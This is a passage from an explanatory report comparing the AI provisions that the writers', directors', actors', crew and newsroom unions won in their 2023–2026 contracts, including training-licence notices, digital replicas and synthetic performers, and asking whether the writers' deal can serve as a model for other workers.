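If the plaintiffs win and other courts follow, a developer that wanted to train on Ana's thriller would need the studio's permission. The studio could refuse, which Ana might prefer, or it could sell a licence and keep all the money, because copyright law would not entitle her to a share. Under the MBA, the guild would get a notice and perhaps a meeting. The ruling also would not stop the studio from training its own model on a script it owns.

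The guild would still gain some bargaining power. Jonathan Handel, an entertainment lawyer, told TheWrap that he did not expect another major licensing deal until the studios' lawyers were sure of the law. A clear win for copyright owners could therefore lead to the licences that G.2 covers, giving the guild revenue to bargain over. Writers who own their scripts, such as an unsold screenplay or one bought back from a studio, would benefit more directly because AI developers would need their permission.

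If OpenAI wins, separated rights will help little against outside developers, since fair use overrides a writer's rights as well as a studio's. Some developers might still pay studios for clean, complete files they could not easily get elsewhere, and G.2 could apply to those deals. The guild could still bargain for limits on the studios themselves, because a company can agree by contract not to do things copyright law allows.

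## How far have other unions followed the guild on AI?

The directors' and actors' unions have AI terms that overlap with the WGA's, and in 2026 all three unions accepted nearly the same clause on training licences. The similarity doesn't prove that the others copied the writers, because the directors settled first in 2023 and all three negotiate with the AMPTP, which has its own reasons to offer everyone similar terms.

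The best evidence of influence would be a union naming the WGA's contract as its model. Matching contract language is weaker evidence, because the AMPTP may have proposed the same wording to each union. If two unions merely won AI terms in the same year, they may have been reacting to the same technology.

Hollywood also often uses pattern bargaining, in which one union's settlement becomes the starting point for the next. In June 2023 the directors agreed to general pay rises of 5, 4 and 3.5 percent over three years, according to a summary by the DGA (2023), and the writers accepted the same figures in September. The actors got 7, 4 and 3.5 percent in November, which SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet* (2023) called "pattern-breaking". Stage and screen crews then won the same rises as the actors, according to IATSE's *2024 Summary of Basic Agreement Negotiations*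 (2024). The directors' settlement probably limited what the writers could win, and the actors' higher first-year rise helped the crews.

### The directors settled first

The DGA (2023) announced its deal on June 3, a month into the writers' strike. The companies agreed to keep assigning directors' duties to people covered by the contract, and accepted that generative AI is not a person. They also had to consult the director before using AI in connection with creative elements. They would meet at least twice a year to discuss their plans for AI and "appropriate remuneration" for any training on members' work.

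The WGA seems to have followed the directors on two points. In May the AMPTP had offered the writers annual meetings on technology, but after the directors got two meetings a year, the writers and actors did too. The statement that AI is not a person also appeared in the directors' deal before the AMPTP's August offer to the writers, although the companies had already argued in May that a writer had to be a person. The writers' strike may have helped the directors, since the companies had good reason to settle with one union while another was picketing, but it is hard to tell whether it won the directors anything on AI.

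Reynolds considered the directors' terms simpler and less protective than the writers'. Dissenting directors complained that studios only had to consult them, and that the deal neither restricted AI training nor guaranteed payment for it. These criticisms are fair, but the DGA's contract does bar studios from handing a director's duties to a model. The writers wanted a similar promise and never got it, so a studio can generate a screenplay without breaking Article 72. The studios probably gave up little by making the promise to directors in 2023, when few people could see how a machine would direct a film.

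### Why the actors needed different rules

The actors went on strike in July 2023. One of their main concerns was the digital replica, a computer-made copy of a performer's voice or likeness. Because a studio does not own an actor's face the way it can own a writer's script, the actors could plausibly demand a right to refuse to be copied.

By October the studios had offered to require consent, but the two sides disagreed about when an actor would give it. SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, objected that actors would have to sign away their likeness for a whole franchise on their first day of work, when they had little power to refuse. Reynolds quotes him calling this "fictional consent". Under the November settlement, a producer that wants to reuse a replica in another film must normally get consent at the time of use. It can get consent at the first hiring only if it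 identifies the other project and describes the intended use. The performer must also be working on that project, or have died before production begins.

The actors' pay rule is closer to the writers'. If a producer hires an actor at a daily rate and uses her replica in a scene that would have taken her two days to film, the producer generally owes her two days' pay, plus residuals if the replica stays in the film and her own performance would have earned them. Article 72 similarly requires a studio to pay a writer as if no machine draft existed. Both rules remove much of the saving that would make the technology attractive.

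The actors also had to deal with "synthetic performers", AI-generated characters that look like real people but are not recognisable as any particular person. They don't use anyone's likeness, so the problem is closer to that of writers whom a studio never hires. Under the 2023 terms, a producer that used a synthetic performer instead of an actor in a human role had to notify the union and bargain over "appropriate consideration, if any". The WGA has no equivalent to even this modest right, because Article 72 doesn't require a studio to notify the guild if it films a machine-written script without hiring a writer.

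Under SAG-AFTRA's 2025 commercials contract, a producer that uses a synthetic performer in a commercial with at least one human principal on camera must pay 1.5 session fees for the synthetic performer, plus pension and health contributions (DLA Piper, 2025). A similar fee for AI-generated scripts would fill the largest gap in Article 72 of the Writers Guild's contract.

### The 2026 contracts

SAG-AFTRA opened the 2026 round of contract talks in February. It paused after five weeks so that the studios could negotiate with the WGA, and reached its own deal on May 2, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios*. The writers had settled on April 4. The directors followed on June 9, according to the DGA (2026).

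The actors' and directors' contracts run for four years, like the writers'. So do the television animation contracts that SAG-AFTRA's members approved in October (Ray, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*). The shared length is poor evidence that the other unions copied the writers, because the AMPTP wanted longer contracts and offered record health contributions to get them, according to TheWrap's *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details*.

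The table compares the main AI terms after the 2026 round.

| | WGA | DGA | SAG-AFTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| May AI do the job? | Yes, but an AI draft can't lower the pay of a writer who works from it | No, a person must perform directors' duties | In a human role, only if it adds "significant additional value" |
| When must a company disclose AI use? | When it gives a writer AI-generated text | While negotiating the director's employment | When it wants to use a synthetic performer in a human role |
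| Regular meetings on AI | Twice a year | Twice a year | Twice a year |
| Notice of training licences | Yes, for scripts and, on the guild's reading, projects based on them | Yes, for directors' work | Yes, for recorded performances |
| Guaranteed pay for training | No | No | No |

The unions' notice clauses are the most similar. The actors' version has the same main conditions as the WGA's, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026): an unaffiliated licensee, compensation to the producer, and a public-facing, commercially available system. It also requires the same confidential meeting, on request, to discuss "remuneration, if any". The trade report *DGA Members Ratify Four-Year Contract* says the directors' term is consistent with both earlier deals.

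This is good evidence of a pattern, but it doesn't show who started it. The WGA signed first, but the actors had already been negotiating for five weeks, so either union or the AMPTP could have drafted the clause. TheWrap reported that the AMPTP also refused to share AI licensing revenue throughout the round. If the writers did set the pattern, the other two unions adopted its main weakness too.

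The actors' clause expressly covers performances "in photography and/or soundtrack", so it applies to finished films and programmes. The WGA says its own notice right covers both writers' scripts and the projects produced from them, but that depends on the guild's reading of the term "literary material".

The actors have a stronger remedy than the writers. If a producer breaks the rules on synthetic performers, the actors' union can seek damages beyond what a human would have earned. A studio that hides an AI draft from a writer may owe little more than the missing fee and interest, so the actors' rule should deter evasion better. But the producers' statement on when they will use synthetic performers is vague. They said they do not intend to put one in a human role unless it adds "significant additional value" to the film, compared with what a digital replica could do, and a producer will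 usually be able to name some benefit.

The directors mainly gained control over AI-generated footage, which addresses the complaint that studios only had to consult them. DGA's *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026) summarises the change as "footage is footage", meaning that the director directs it whether it comes from a camera or a computer. Directors also learn about planned AI use while they are still negotiating the job, whereas a writer may learn of an AI-generated draft only when the studio hands it over.

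### Crews, video games and newsrooms

The WGA's contract protects a writer's right not to use a text generator, but the 2024 contract of IATSE, the crews' union, lets employers assign AI tools to workers. Work done with those tools stays covered by the contract. A studio could tell an illustrator to use an image generator, for example, but could not require the illustrator to write prompts that displace another covered employee.

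Other IATSE terms resemble those of the actors and writers. A company cannot make consent to a body scan a condition of employment, and it can reject an employee's use of AI, much as a studio can reject a writer's. IATSE can also request quarterly meetings with individual companies. A joint committee was to develop AI training for workers. The directors won an employer-funded skills programme two years later, so they could have followed IATSE's example rather than the writers'.

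Video game performers struck for 11 months in 2024 and 2025, largely over AI. They approved a contract with 95 percent of the vote, according to *Video game performers approve contract to officially end nearly yearlong strike*. The contract gives performers control over their likenesses, among other protections, but likeness concerns film actors more than writers. Both branches of the WGA joined the DGA, IATSE and six other unions in a statement of support published by SAG-AFTRA. The unions spoke of a shared "need to fight back against the threat of AI", but they did not cite the WGA's contract or anyone else's, so the statement shows solidarity without showing that other unions followed the WGA.

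The contract most explicitly linked to the 2023 strike is one of the guild's own. In January 2025, WGA East (2025) announced a contract for its members at ABC News, where it represents about 150 people. ABC agreed not to lay off current staff because of generative AI and to give three weeks' notice of any AI system that employees may have to use. It must also bargain over the effects of new systems and meet the union twice a year. TheWrap's *ABC News Writers Ratify WGA East Contract That Includes AI Protections* described the bargaining and the meetings as requirements that Hollywood studios accepted to end the strike. The studios did agree to meetings, but Article 72 does not require them to bargain over each new system.

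CBS News 24/7, the network's streaming service, agreed to similar notice and meetings in April 2026. Its 60 unionised staff can also refuse a byline on work made with generative AI, according to WGA East (2026). TheWrap's *CBS News 24/7 Union Ratifies Contract With AI Guardrails* reported that CBS must pay 1.5 times the normal severance to anyone it lays off because of AI. The higher severance makes replacing people with AI more expensive, as Article 72 does for machine drafts, but it doesn't depend on screenwriting fees or credit rules.

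### Is the strike a model for other workers?

Carpenter wrote in *6 major takeaways from Hollywood writers' new WGA contract* (2023) that the guild's win had implications across the industry. Later contracts in entertainment and news partly support this, but the case is much harder to make for workers elsewhere.

The MBA covers a whole industry, but only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, and many of those bargain with a single employer. Even WGA East has to organise much of its own field one employer at a time. *WGAE Members at RadicalMedia Ratify First Union Contract* (Phillips, November 2026) reported that staff at one documentary producer saw their first contract as a milestone towards organising the whole nonfiction industry. A company that accepts strict AI terms alone may worry that competitors will undercut it, which is less of a problem when they have all signed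 the same contract.

Article 72 also depends on rules that most workplaces lack. The MBA already set different fees for an original screenplay and a rewrite, and had a system for deciding who wrote what. A salaried customer service agent has no equivalent of a first-draft fee for a contract to protect.

WGA West's own staff went on strike in February 2026, and the guild had to explain why their first contract was taking so long. In *WGAW's Staff Union Negotiations*, it told members that the MBA's foundations were 90 years old, and that writers usually negotiate over a few terms in a 700-page agreement, whereas the staff union had to settle every clause from scratch. The guild had an interest in making this argument, but it applies to almost any newly organised workplace.

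Few workers could stop production for as long as the writers did. The CBS News 24/7 staff walked out for one day. AI could weaken strikes further if employers can use it to keep working without the strikers. In 2026, the actors anticipated this by barring producers from using a performer's digital replica during a strike if that use requires consent and the performer could refuse to work. Article 72 of the writers' agreement has no such rule for machine-written scripts.

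Meetings and advance notice, which require little of employers, are the parts of the Hollywood deals that have spread most easily. A promise about jobs is worth more, and salaried workers may be better placed to get one than screenwriters, whom studios hire project by project. WGA West offered its 115 unionised staff a guarantee that its use of AI would not reduce the number of their positions. The deal the two sides reached in May 2026 protects those positions from replacement by AI, according to the staff union, as reported in TheWrap's *Writers Guild Staff Union Reaches Tentative Agreement With WGA* (2026). No studio has made an equivalent promise to the guild's own members.
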